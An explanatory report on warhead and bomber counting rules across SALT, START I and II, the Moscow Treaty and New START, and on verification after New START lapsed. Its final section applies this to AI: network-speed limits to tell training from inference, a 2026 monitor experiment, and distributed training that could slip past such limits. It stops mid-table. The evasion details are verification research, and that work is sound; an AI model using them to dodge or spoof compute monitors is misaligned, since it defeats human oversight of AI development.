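These figures are somewhat generous because they hold only if all ten visits go to missiles and none to bombers, and if the hosts cannot remove extra warheads once they know which base the inspectors have chosen. Even so, inspections would probably reveal a large and lasting violation. They might miss a small one, but it would bring little advantage. Putting four extra warheads on each of five percent of the missiles in a force of 400 would add 80 warheads, about five percent of the ceiling.

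Under SALT II's launcher rule, the discovery of one hidden MIRVed missile could make every launcher of its type count. Discovering a violation would have revealed less under New START. If a missile carried one more warhead than was listed, the other government would know that the list was wrong but not by how much, and would have to judge whether it had found a clerical error or part of a larger deception.

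### What the more accurate count cost

New START required each side to disclose information that START I had let both keep secret. Inspectors learned how many warheads each missile at a base carried, which would be useful to a military planner and had been secret throughout the SALT years. In 1975 an American general had worried about letting Soviet inspectors even walk past the electronics at Malmstrom. By 2010 each government had 15 years' experience with the other's inspectors under START I, and the Congressional Research Service reports that both were much less concerned with blocking every conceivable way to cheat.

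The record supports their confidence reasonably well. Baker found that, as of 2023, the systems that verified START I, New START and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no known major failures. An undetected violation would not appear in that record, but it would have had to escape the data exchanges, satellites and inspections alike.

New START also made it easier to remove a weapon from the count. A government could disable a silo by filling it with gravel or by using a method of its own. It might have to demonstrate the method, but the other side had no right to reject it. The four converted submarines left the count after the United States showed them to Russian inspectors. The Navy could also disable four of the 24 tubes on each remaining submarine without cutting up the hull.

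Russia came to dislike this freedom and objected to the procedures the United States used to remove submarine tubes and bombers from the count. In March 2019 its ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, said Moscow would not discuss extending the treaty until the United States had dealt with its concerns. Moscow later dropped the condition, but the dispute still shows a risk in letting one side design its own procedures for removing weapons from the count, since the other side has to believe that the change is hard to undo.

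The larger drawback of New START was that it didn't restrict unused warhead spaces on missiles. START I required a government to destroy the old platform when it removed more than two warheads from a missile, and limited the total number it could remove. Under New START, a missile with room for eight warheads could carry two and count as two for as long as the owner liked. The owner could put the other six back, which specialists call uploading, without needing a new missile.

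In September 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Donald Trump's arms control envoy, told a Russian newspaper that if Moscow rejected American terms for extending New START, the United States would let the treaty lapse and promptly restore warheads it had removed. START I's attributed numbers had often overstated how many warheads the missiles carried, but they were closer than New START's counts to the number the missiles could carry after a few months' work.

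### The inspections stop

The United States and Russia extended New START in early 2021 for the full five years it allowed, but inspections had already stopped. According to a fact sheet from NTI, a Washington organisation that works on nuclear risks, both governments had agreed to halt them during the COVID-19 pandemic. They also stopped meeting in the Bilateral Consultative Commission, the treaty's forum for disputes. The United States tried to restart the inspections and meetings in the second half of 2022, but Russia refused.

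In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START, citing American support for Ukraine. Russia promised to stay within the treaty's limits but stopped implementing its verification provisions. The United States called the suspension unlawful and found Russia in violation for refusing inspections and meetings.

The effect on the warhead count became clear two years later. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit "by a small number during portions of 2024". Under START I, the United States could have checked this by counting launchers by satellite and multiplying by the number of warheads attributed to each type of missile. Under New START, the count depended on how many warheads were actually under the nose cones. Because Russia had stopped the inspections, US intelligence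 agencies could not show a violation, and Russia could not prove that it had complied.

### Since February 5, 2026

In September 2025, Putin offered to keep observing New START's central limits for a year after the treaty ended, without verification. Trump said it sounded like a good idea, but the treaty expired on February 5, 2026 without a formal American reply (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). Trump instead called for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty." Negotiators in Abu Dhabi had reportedly discussed a six-month informal arrangement. The Kremlin confirmed the report, but American officials did not.

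Six days after the expiry, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them. Russia can check part of that condition by using satellites to count American missiles, submarines and bombers, but it cannot see whether the United States has exceeded 1,550 warheads. For that, it would have to rely on spies or on American openness, which already gave the Soviet Union an advantage in 1975.

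The United States has kept the option of uploading. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, said in February that it "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" which the president could order into use. Rose Gottemoeller, the chief American negotiator of New START, warned senators that if both countries began uploading, Russia could quickly move ahead. *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* (Balzer 2026) argued in October that the administration would be right to upload anyway.

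Talks on a replacement have hardly begun. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that they should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). He also warned that they would take a long time. On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They gave no timetable and announced no arms control negotiations (Reuters, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*).

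China has long refused to join such negotiations until the other two make deep cuts. Xi did not repeat that condition in his statement for the summit, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission may be significant, but the joint declaration included no steps towards limiting any country's arsenal.

### What each side can still count

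Analysts can still count silos, submarines and bombers by satellite and follow flight tests by radar. But New START's ban on interfering with such monitoring ended with the treaty, as did the data exchanges that helped analysts interpret what they saw. Mobile missiles are the hardest to count, because without notifications and serial numbers it is hard to tell whether two sightings are of the same launcher.

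Without either treaty's rules, each side can only estimate a range for the other's warheads. If satellites find 100 missiles of a type tested with six re-entry vehicles, and each carries at least one, the total lies between 100 and 600. Under START I, the two sides would have counted 600 by agreement. Under New START, the side that owned the missiles would have declared a total of, say, 350, and the other side's inspectors would have checked a sample. Earlier inspections give analysts a good idea of where in the range Russia used to be, but they are more than six years old, and satellites would not show whether Russia had since added warheads to its missiles.

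After the Shenzhen summit, Lewis (2026) proposed in *The 700 Club* that the United States, Russia and China limit only what they can see. Each would pledge to keep no more than 700 deployed ICBMs, submarine missiles and heavy bombers, which was the New START limit. All three are already below that number, and the pledge would require only a list of the systems that count, not inspectors. The proposal resembles the 1972 launcher count and, like it, does not limit warheads. Lewis acknowledges that it would not stop China from adding them.

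China's silos would make even the launcher count difficult, because some of them are empty. New START counted a silo as deployed only if it held a missile, and while the treaty was working, inspections and data exchanges could help confirm which silos did. Under START I, every finished silo would have counted as loaded. A pledge without inspectors would require either counting silos that China says are empty or taking China's word for which ones are. Lewis sees the pledge mainly as a way to gain time for talks and does not claim that the result would be precise.

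## START I to New START: how many warheads a bomber counts for

START I often counted a missile as having more warheads than it carried. It usually undercounted the weapons on bombers, as the negotiators intended. An American B-52 equipped for 20 air-launched cruise missiles (ALCMs) counted as ten warheads, and a bomber that carried only bombs and short-range missiles counted as one.

### START I's figures

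Article III(4) of START I, in the U.S. State Department text, attributed ten warheads to each of the first 150 American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear ALCMs, and eight to each of the first 180 Soviet ones. Each additional bomber counted as the number of ALCMs for which it was "actually equipped". That number came from the best-equipped aircraft of the same type and variant, much as in SALT II's limit on average loads. The bomber's owner also had to say where it was based.

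The treaty separately limited American bombers to 20 of these missiles each and Soviet bombers to 16.

| Force | Warheads counted | Weapons it could carry |
|---|---|---|
| 150 American bombers with 20 ALCMs each | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 160 American bombers with 20 ALCMs each | 1,700 | 3,200 |
| 180 Soviet bombers with 16 ALCMs each | 1,440 | 2,880 |
| 100 American bombers with 16 bombs or short-range missiles each | 100 | 1,600 |

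At full load, each side's ALCM bombers counted as half the warheads they could carry. For the United States, this discount covered only the first 150 ALCM bombers, and the 151st counted as 20 warheads. The discount for bombs was much larger and applied to any number of aircraft.

A side that used its full allowance of 4,900 missile warheads still had 1,100 warheads left under the ceiling of 6,000. The United States could have used these for 100 ALCM bombers and 100 bombers carrying bombs. Those bombers could have carried 3,600 weapons, for a true total of 8,500. In April 1990 The Washington Post called this "deliberate undercounting of bomber weapons" and reported that the treaty would leave room for 1,633 new short-range missiles, at least 1,200 advanced cruise missiles and thousands of new bombs that the United States planned to build.

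### Why bombers got a discount

A bomber takes hours to reach the other superpower and its crew can turn back on the way, while a missile arrives in about half an hour and cannot be recalled. Bombers are therefore poorly suited to a surprise attack on the other side's silos, and American negotiators wanted a treaty to make them more attractive than missiles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Some Thoughts on the Bomber Counting Rule* (2010) repeats this argument and quotes the former diplomat Steven Pifer, who traced the preference for bombers through about 40 years of American policy.

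Bombers also had to get past air defences. The 1972 treaty had kept missile defences small, so most missile warheads would reach their targets, but no treaty limited air defences, and the Soviet Union had built many. Edward Rowny, a retired general who negotiated for the United States, recalls that the Soviet side at first wanted every bomber weapon to count the same as a missile warhead. The Americans answered that they needed the extra weapons to penetrate Soviet defences.

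The air-defence argument was much stronger for American bombers than for Soviet ones, which would have met far weaker defences. Some officials in Washington later worried that this difference would make the discount favour the Soviet Union in the long run.

### One warhead for a load of bombs

In 1985 the Soviet Union proposed a ceiling of 6,000 "nuclear charges". According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S.-Soviet Arms Talks*, bombs and short-range missiles on American bombers would have counted toward it. The two sides settled the matter in Reykjavik, where Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev met on October 11 and 12, 1986, and their advisers negotiated through the night.

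At Reykjavik in October 1986, Paul Nitze led the American advisers and Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the Soviet General Staff, led the Soviet ones. According to the minutes kept by a Soviet lieutenant named Popov, *Soviet-American High Level Meeting, Reykjavik, 11-12 October 1986* (1986), Akhromeyev rejected the claim that bombers with cruise missiles were less destabilising than other weapons. He said such a bomber was worth as much as a missile because it could strike targets inside a defended area from up to 2,500 kilometres away. Nitze was willing to limit cruise missiles but would not count bombs.

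Akhromeyev accepted that bombs and short-range missiles were different because they could not fly far. Late in the session he offered to count a bomber carrying only these weapons as one launcher and one warhead, like an old single-warhead Minuteman. A bomber that also carried a cruise missile would count as two warheads. Nitze, who had wanted the bombs to count for nothing, at first said that this changed the issue and was not entirely fair. He then accepted the offer on condition that the text made the rule clear.

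Rowny remembers the offer as a pleasant surprise and "entirely satisfactory". He also says he had suggested the idea to two Soviet officials in September, but his accounts of what he suggested differ. In one passage, a bomber's bombs count as one warhead. In another, all its cruise missiles do, which is not what Akhromeyev offered.

In the minutes, Nitze and Akhromeyev argued about range, air defences and what each side's forces were worth. Neither defended the figure of one warhead per bomber on the grounds that bombs were hard to count. That figure was a compromise between the Soviet demand to count every bomb and the American wish to count none.

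### How cruise missile bombers came to count as ten

Later that month, the White House (1986) told its delegation that each ALCM would count as one warhead, but that the rules for counting ALCMs were still to be worked out. The two sides were still arguing about those rules in June 1989, when *Memorandum From Richard Davis of the National Security Council Staff* (Davis, 1989) summarised the American options.

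The United States had proposed to count every ALCM bomber as ten warheads, however many missiles it carried. Soviet negotiators wanted to count each bomber as the maximum number of missiles it could carry. They objected that a future wide-bodied aircraft might carry dozens of missiles and still count as ten warheads. Fifty such aircraft with 60 missiles each would have carried 3,000 missiles but counted as 500 warheads.

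Davis gave a real verification argument for a fixed number. Ground crews could change a bomber's load quickly, so inspectors could not rely on what they saw on one day. Davis admitted that a fixed number avoided this problem only because it "defines away the problem of counting ALCM capacity". But the argument did not favor ten over other numbers, since inspectors would only have had to count the bombers whether each one counted for six, ten or 20. The United States had earlier proposed six, and returning to it was one of the options in 1989.

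According to the options paper, the United States needed many bomber weapons to cover its targets, and officials had judged this more important than limiting similar Soviet forces. Bomber weapons therefore had to be "heavily discounted" if they were to count toward the 6,000 limit at all.

The final rule gave each side part of what it wanted. The United States kept its discount for 150 aircraft, and the Soviet method applied to any beyond that. The limit of 20 missiles per American bomber addressed the fear of wide-bodied missile carriers, as did a ban on putting nuclear weapons on large aircraft that had a range of at least 8,000 kilometres and were not originally built as bombers.

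### Bombers and missiles that look alike

START I kept a type rule for bombers. If one bomber of a type had nuclear ALCMs, every bomber of that type counted as having them, except any that lacked them and looked different from those that had them. SALT II had used visible differences in much the same way. The rule did not apply to a type if nobody had ever flight-tested a nuclear ALCM from it.

Suppose the United States had 100 bombers of one type and equipped 40 for ALCMs. If all 100 looked alike, they would count as 1,000 warheads. If the other 60 were distinguishable and carried only bombs, the total would be 460. The United States would therefore have a strong reason to mark its aircraft.

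Crews could still refit a marked bomber to carry long-range nuclear ALCMs, so START I also required each side to store these missiles at least 100 kilometres from any base for bombers not equipped to carry them. This would not have prevented a refit, but crews would have had to bring the missiles from elsewhere, and satellites or inspectors might have noticed the movement.

A conventional cruise missile can look exactly like a nuclear one, so START I presumed that every long-range air-launched cruise missile of a type first tested from a heavy bomber by the end of 1988 was nuclear. A later type could be left out of the count only if it was non-nuclear and distinguishable from the nuclear types.

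The American papers of 1989 acknowledged the weakness of the exemption for later missiles. Satellite images could show differences in the missiles' shapes but not the kind of warhead inside, and they could not show missiles in a bomb bay. Some officials wanted to treat every long-range ALCM as nuclear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to protect future conventional missiles, which Davis called the "overriding objective" of the American position.

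The United States also tried to protect conventional missiles by counting only those with a range above 1,500 kilometres. Moscow wanted to keep SALT II's threshold of 600 kilometres, and START I kept it. The lower threshold was easier to defend on verification grounds, because American estimates of a cruise missile's range could be wrong by a factor of two. A missile estimated to fly just under 1,500 kilometres might fly almost 3,000.

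### Counting what a bomber is equipped for

START II, which George H. W. Bush and Boris Yeltsin signed in January 1993, ended the discount. It counted every nuclear weapon a bomber was equipped to carry, including bombs and short-range missiles. The table compares the figures for some of the bombers in the treaty's data annex.

| Bomber | START I | START II |
|---|---|---|
| B-52H with ALCMs | 10 | 20 |
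| B-1B or B-2 without ALCMs | 1 | 16 |
| Tupolev-95 equipped for 16 ALCMs | 8 | 16 |
| Tupolev-95 equipped for six ALCMs | 8 | 6 |
| Tupolev-160 with ALCMs | 8 | 12 |

START I usually undercounted the missiles a bomber could carry, but it overcounted those on the six-missile Tupolev-95. The fixed figure of eight was two more than the aircraft was equipped to carry.

Under START II, each side would have shown the other's inspectors one bomber of every version. Inspectors could also have examined the weapons bays and external mounts of bombers at their bases. They would have checked how many weapons an aircraft was fitted to carry, which is easier than finding out what it would carry in a war. To change that number, a country would have had to give 90 days' notice and display the refitted aircraft.

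In 1989 Davis called it "virtually impossible" to verify the loads of particular bombers. Refitting a bomber was no harder in 1993, but the Cold War had ended and both governments had accepted closer inspections. The difficulty in 1989 therefore depended partly on how much access the two governments would allow. START II never entered into force, so nobody learned whether the inspections would have detected a quick refit.

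Its method had an unwelcome side effect for the United States. The Air Force had a conventional version of its nuclear ALCM, and both counted as nuclear because they looked the same from outside. This made little difference while every B-52 with ALCMs counted as ten warheads anyway, but it became more important once the count depended on how many missiles a bomber could carry.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *For Bombers, Does START Equal Stop?* (2000) describes how American planners prepared for START III, a proposed treaty with a ceiling of 2,000 to 2,500 warheads. They expected to have at most 500 warheads left for the B-52s. One plan was to equip 75 of these bombers to carry six weapons each, a total of 450. That would also have limited each bomber to six conventional cruise missiles, although it had room for 20.

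Another plan was to keep 61 B-52s for nuclear missions and use 14 only for conventional ones. The United States would have had to prove that those 14 could no longer carry nuclear ALCMs, which meant removing the missile mounts. But the conventional missile needed the same mounts, and no other American aircraft was set up to carry it.

START II let each side move up to 100 bombers to conventional missions without rebuilding them, but only if they had never counted as ALCM carriers. This exemption was open to the B-1B but not the B-52H. In May 2000 General Michael Ryan, the Air Force's chief of staff, asked senators for "counting-rule relief". His bombers had used conventional missiles in recent wars, and he wanted to stop a nuclear limit from reducing the number they could use. His request had nothing to do with uncertainty about Russian forces.

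### Counting what is stored at the base

Under the Moscow Treaty, which had no counting rule, the United States counted weapons loaded on its bombers or stored at their bases. Hans Kristensen, who studies nuclear forces at the Federation of American Scientists, reported in 2010 that the United States had moved large numbers of bombs and cruise missiles from those bases to central storage over the previous five years.

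The American method came closer to the number of weapons ready for use than any fixed figure could. It also made the count easy to lower, since the United States could truck weapons to another depot without changing the bombers. The move did reduce what the bombers could deliver at short notice, because bringing the weapons back would have taken longer than loading them from a bunker beside the runway. But Russia could not have confirmed the move without looking inside the bunkers.

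Suppose a country has 80 B-52Hs equipped for 20 ALCMs each and 20 B-2s equipped for 16 bombs each, with 500 weapons stored at their bases. The four treaties give very different totals for this force.

| Rule | Total |
|---|---|
| START I: ten for each ALCM bomber, one for each of the others | 820 |
| START II: every weapon a bomber is equipped for | 1,920 |
| Moscow Treaty: the American definition | 500 |
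| New START: one for each bomber | 100 |

### The dispute of 2010

New START counted actual warheads on missiles but, as the Congressional Research Service explains, only one for each deployed nuclear bomber. In March 2010, shortly before the signing, Kristensen called this a "fake" counting rule. He estimated that the United States had about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads and Russia about 2,600. Under the new rule they would count as roughly 1,650 and 1,740, leaving out some 450 American and 860 Russian weapons. Kristensen noted that the combined total left out was more than all the other nuclear-armed states had between them.

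He also objected that the discount left room for more missile warheads, because New START had no separate ceiling for them. If the 450 uncounted American weapons had counted, they would have used up 29 percent of the 1,550 limit. The discount had once favoured slow bomber weapons over fast missiles, but it could now let the United States use that room to keep more missile warheads.

Kristensen said that both countries could deploy more warheads than the Moscow Treaty's upper limit of 2,200. By his figures, this was easier for Russia, which would reach 2,410 if it deployed up to the new limit and kept its 860 uncounted weapons. The United States would reach only 2,000 and would have to add bomber weapons to exceed the old limit. He doubted that Russia would use the extra room for missile warheads, because it was retiring many of its older missiles.

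Conservative critics made similar complaints. New Paradigms Forum's *The "New START" Agreement* noted that a country at the bottom of the Moscow Treaty's range, with 1,700 warheads, would have to remove only 150, and argued that the bomber rule might make even that cut unnecessary. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* objected that the treaty had also dropped START I's limit on ALCMs per bomber. Without that limit, a country could put more missiles on each bomber, and each bomber would still count as one warhead.

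Defenders of the rule replied that neither country normally kept nuclear weapons on its bombers. The Arms Control Association published the argument that counting actual loads therefore would not work, and that the negotiators had agreed on a somewhat arbitrary figure. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that even one warhead per bomber was an overcount if "deployed" meant loaded on the aircraft.

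That reply is consistent with New START's treatment of missiles, whose stored warheads did not count either. But crews can load a bomber from a bunker on the same base much faster than technicians can add warheads to a whole force of missiles. The dispute was therefore partly about what "deployed" should mean, which no inspection could have settled.

### Why one and not ten?

American officials told Kristensen that the United States wanted to count the actual number of bomber weapons, but that Russia refused to let inspectors into the storage bunkers at its bases. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation gives the same account but is unsure of Russia's motive, which may have been to keep inspectors out or to keep excluding stored weapons from its count, as it had under the Moscow Treaty.

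Its refusal explains why New START did not count the weapons at each base, but not why the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Kristensen asked why the negotiators had not chosen ten, as in START I, or 12, roughly the average load. Neither number would have required inspectors to enter a bunker, because they would still have counted only aircraft. The Center answered that one was a negotiating compromise.

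A country with 60 nuclear bombers had room for 1,490 missile warheads when each bomber counted as one warhead, but would have had room for 950 if each had counted as ten. Kristensen reported that both governments had resisted significant changes to their forces, and counting each bomber as one warhead let them avoid many of the cuts that a more realistic count would have required.

Russia may have had a further reason to prefer New START's rule of counting each bomber as one warhead. If bomber weapons had counted in full, the United States would probably have made room under the warhead limit by taking warheads off its submarine missiles. A stricter count might therefore have left more empty spaces on American missiles, which the United States could have refilled later.

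The argument that bombers are slow and recallable gives a rival a reason to accept an undercount in negotiations, but it does not make the count more accurate. The Center used it to argue that neither side would gain much from the rule, and later added that any advantage would go to the United States, which had more nuclear-capable bombers. By Kristensen's estimates, however, Russia had almost twice as many uncounted bomber weapons as the United States.

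## What chip numbers and network speed reveal about AI training

Under New START, an inspector could open a missile and count its warheads, but an inspector in a data centre cannot see whether its chips are serving customers or training a new model, because the same chips can do both.

A language model consists of parameters, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds to text. Training adjusts these parameters, usually by making the model predict trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) and correcting its mistakes. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs, such as answers to customers' questions. Both consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, so companies use the same specialised chips for both. One of the best known is Nvidia's H100, and analysts often express computing capacity in H100-equivalents.

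A cluster is a set of AI chips networked so they can work on one task. Its interconnect consists of the links that carry data between chips or groups of chips.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, points out that the biggest data centres use too much power and land to hide. Finding out what they are doing is much harder. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubted that power use would distinguish training from inference if a government were trying to mislead observers. They saw more promise in the speed of the links between chips. Satellites cannot see cables as they can see missile silos, so inspectors would have to enter the data centre, but they would not need to see the operator's code or data.

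### How many chips it takes

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per parameter for each training token. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Scher and Thiergart assume that an H100 achieves 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training. At that speed, the time needed to train Llama 3.1 depends on the number of chips as follows.

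| H100 chips working together | Time to train Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|
| 16 | 188 years |
| 128 | 23 years |
| 1,024 | 2.9 years |
| 16,384 | 67 days |

A raw count of chips goes out of date quickly. By Rahman's figures, a rack of 72 newer Nvidia GB200 chips has the capacity of about 164 H100s, so H100-equivalents are a better unit.

A low chip count is more informative than a high one. A company with 16,384 H100s may be using them all to serve customers, but a company with 16 could not train a model like Llama 3.1 within a lifetime unless its chips worked with others elsewhere. Whether they can depends largely on the network links between them.

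### Why training needs fast links

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes data parallelism, the simplest way to divide up training. Suppose a developer has 128 groups of chips, each holding a full copy of the model. At each step, every group processes a different share of a batch of text and uses it to calculate gradients, which are corrections to the model's parameters. The groups then average their gradients and apply the same corrections, so all the copies are identical at the start of the next step. Because each parameter has its own gradient, every group has to send and receive about as much data as the model contains.

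Copies that serve customers do not need to exchange anything with each other. Each takes a question as a string of tokens and returns an answer as another string.

In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) estimate the network traffic needed for training and inference with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. In training, at two bytes per gradient, each group would have to send about 1.34 terabytes at every step and receive the same amount. If a step takes ten seconds, the total is 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, which they round down to 10¹¹. For inference, they consider a group of 72 chips, each processing 10,000 tokens a second. At two bytes per token, the group needs about 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes a second, or roughly 10⁶. Training therefore requires about 100,000 times as much traffic.

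Scher and Thiergart had estimated an even larger gap for Llama 3.1, with 131 gigabytes (GB) a second in each direction for training and 85 kilobytes (KB) a second for inference, a ratio of about 1.5 million. Their inference figure was lower mainly because they assumed each chip processed only about 310 tokens a second. Faster inference has evidently narrowed the gap, but it is still very large.

### The 2026 experiment

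Sarbakysh and Moskvin published their results on July 30, 2026. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the 2024 report, supervised the project, so the people testing the idea already thought it was promising.

They used two machines from Microsoft's cloud service, each with two Nvidia A100s, an older type of chip. A link of 100 gigabits (12.5 gigabytes) a second joined the machines. For training, they continued training two existing models, Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters and a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion. For inference, one model answered text prompts, another generated images from captions, and a third produced five-second videos. Software on each machine recorded the traffic.

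| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, both models | 2 to 3 GB a second on average |
| Low-communication training | Little between bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes (MB) a second |
| Text inference | About 10 KB a second on average |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB a second |
| Video generation | Below 1 MB a second, with long quiet periods |

They proposed a limit of 1 MB a second. All the inference workloads stayed below it once the model had loaded, and ordinary training exceeded the limit by a factor of at least 2,000.

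That factor probably overstates the difference in a real data centre. In the ordinary training runs, each of the four chips held only part of the model's parameters and had to fetch the rest from the others at every step, so the link carried parameters as well as gradients. A large operator would keep most of that exchange within a group of closely linked chips, where the limit would not apply.

The low-communication run used DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023. Each machine trained its own copy of the eight-billion-parameter Llama for 500 steps before exchanging its accumulated corrections with the other. This cut the total traffic from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run easily, because the bursts of traffic during these exchanges were at least 150 times the limit.

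A limit of 1 MB a second could either trigger an alarm or physically block faster traffic. If it blocked faster traffic, the 10 TB of the ordinary run would take almost four months to send, but the 100 GB of the low-communication run would take only about 28 hours. The experiment therefore supports using the limit as an alarm more than as a barrier, at least for models this small.

### Where to set the limit

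Larger models have more gradients to exchange, so a cap on network speed slows their training more. Scher and Thiergart calculated a cap for Llama 3.1, assuming that distributed training would exchange gradients a hundred times less often and compress them a hundredfold. Each group would then need 13.1 MB a second. To make training about 100 times slower, they suggested a cap of 1 megabit (125 KB) a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit is eight times higher and would make the same run only about 13 times slower.

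A cap of 125 KB a second is less than a tenth of the 1.4 MB a second that the 72-chip inference group would need. Compression could close this gap for text. Scher and Thiergart think operators could probably compress a token to less than one bit, and at one bit each, the group's 720,000 tokens a second would need only 90 KB. Images would compress much less, so an operator that generated many of them would need a different limit.

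Developers can also divide a model by layers, with each group of chips processing some of the layers and passing intermediate results, called activations, to the next group. This method, pipeline parallelism, needs far less traffic than exchanging all the gradients. Scher and Thiergart considered 128 groups working this way under the 125 KB cap, on a model designed to keep its activations small. The groups could process about 12.5 tokens a second. Even if better compression raised that a hundredfold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's was for Llama 3.1.

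### From software to hardware

Sarbakysh and Moskvin used only four chips, far fewer than a working data centre has. Commercial inference often spreads one model across dozens of chips, and they did not test the techniques that companies use to speed it up. They also did not test other uses of AI chips, such as weather simulation, which might produce heavy network traffic without training anything.

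Their monitor also ran as software on machines the operator would control. They call this version "trivially spoofable". That is a serious weakness if the operator is a government with a reason to lie, but the monitor could still be useful to a company that wanted to show good faith.

Loading a model exceeds the limit even when the operator does nothing wrong. At 125 KB a second, loading Llama 3.1 would take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart suggest network equipment that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin add that a verifier could hold the model on a trusted server and approve it before it moves to the chips.

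Amodo Design, a hardware company, has built a prototype that uses processors attached to the network connection to limit traffic. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, it operates at the level of each tray, the unit of a rack that holds a few chips. They consider it a success but give no measurements. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* describes a similar design that places the limiter at the edge of a 72-chip rack.

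A limiter works only on the connections it covers. Scher and Thiergart propose putting each group of chips in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, in case someone has hidden a transmitter inside.

Amodo is also developing network taps, which record the traffic itself so that a verifier can rerun some of the computation and compare results. Taps could reveal much more than a speed limit, but they need far more engineering. According to *Fides*, an open-source testbed for such taps, of the 17 pieces of work the taps require, Amodo rated only four as active.

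### Training over slow links

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that, without special methods, training a 671-billion-parameter model over home internet connections would take 5,000 years at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits a second. Researchers have shortened the delays by exchanging gradients less often, compressing them, and continuing to compute while the data is in transit.

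The largest runs of this kind at the end of 2025 included Nous Research's Consilience, with 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI found that these runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The figures below compare the 2026 runs with Llama 3.1. Most of the computation figures are estimates based on the rule of thumb above.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Hardware |
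|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | About 20 participants with eight B200 chips each |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 contributors' machines, mostly with consumer chips |
| Orion-100B | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10²⁰ | 48 A100 chips in five data centres |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Up to 16,384 H100 chips in a central cluster |

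Covenant-72B is the most impressive of the three distributed runs. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports results competitive with models trained in ordinary clusters, although anyone with suitable hardware could join the training over the internet. *ImportAI 449* (2026) says the model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but was somewhat dated by 2026. The run used about one-eightieth as much computation as Llama 3.1.

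Pluralis-8B was smaller, but its equipment was much more ordinary. According to *Agora* (2026), it trained for 40 days, and its progress closely matched that of a comparable run in a central cluster, even though machines kept failing.

Orion-100B had the most parameters but was only a trial. Cruz reports in *Orion-100B* that the developers stopped it after about two days because of the cost. It used pipeline parallelism, compressed the activations 64-fold, and trained about 65 percent as fast as it would have with all the chips in one place. That makes Scher and Thiergart's allowance for a hundredfold improvement look about right, but the run's 1.1 billion tokens are far too few to show how good the finished model would have been.

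Large companies are also spreading training across sites. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart at over 96 percent of the speed of training in one. Google DeepMind (2026) introduced a version of DiLoCo that treats distant data centres as separate islands of computing. NeuronFeed's *Google DeepMind unveils Decoupled DiLoCo for distributed AI training* reports that it needs 0.84 gigabits a second across eight data centres, compared with 198 for conventional training. Counting the chips in each building separately could therefore miss a large cluster. But 0.84 gigabits a second is 105 MB a second, about a hundred times Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit.

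Epoch AI estimated that distributed training runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, but doubted that volunteer networks would gather enough chips to catch up this decade. That doubt applies less to governments, which would not need volunteers to supply the chips.

### Rahman's simulation

Rahman, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), simulated a well-funded developer with about two years and many small sites, each with no more computing power than 16 H100s, connected by ordinary internet at 100 megabits a second. The table shows what the hardware would cost at three levels of computation that laws or treaty proposals use as thresholds. The last column shows how much computation an efficient run in a single cluster would need to produce an equally good model.

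| Operations | Hardware cost | Equivalent in a single cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

The small sites cannot hold a model large enough to use so much computation well, so almost four-fifths of it is wasted at the top level. Even so, many companies could afford $31 million, let alone governments. The distributed hardware at that level costs only about three times as much as a central cluster would.

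The highest figures are much less certain than the lowest. Rahman fitted the main efficiency estimates to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, but the simulation extends them to thousands of sites. It also assumes the developer has enough good text to avoid repeating any. Covenant-72B, which came out after Rahman first built the simulator, performed better than some of the simulator's assumptions implied.

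Rahman estimated the hardware cost of reaching 10²⁵ operations at several link speeds, and these results are more useful for judging an interconnect limit.

| Speed of each site's connection | Hardware cost |
|---|---|
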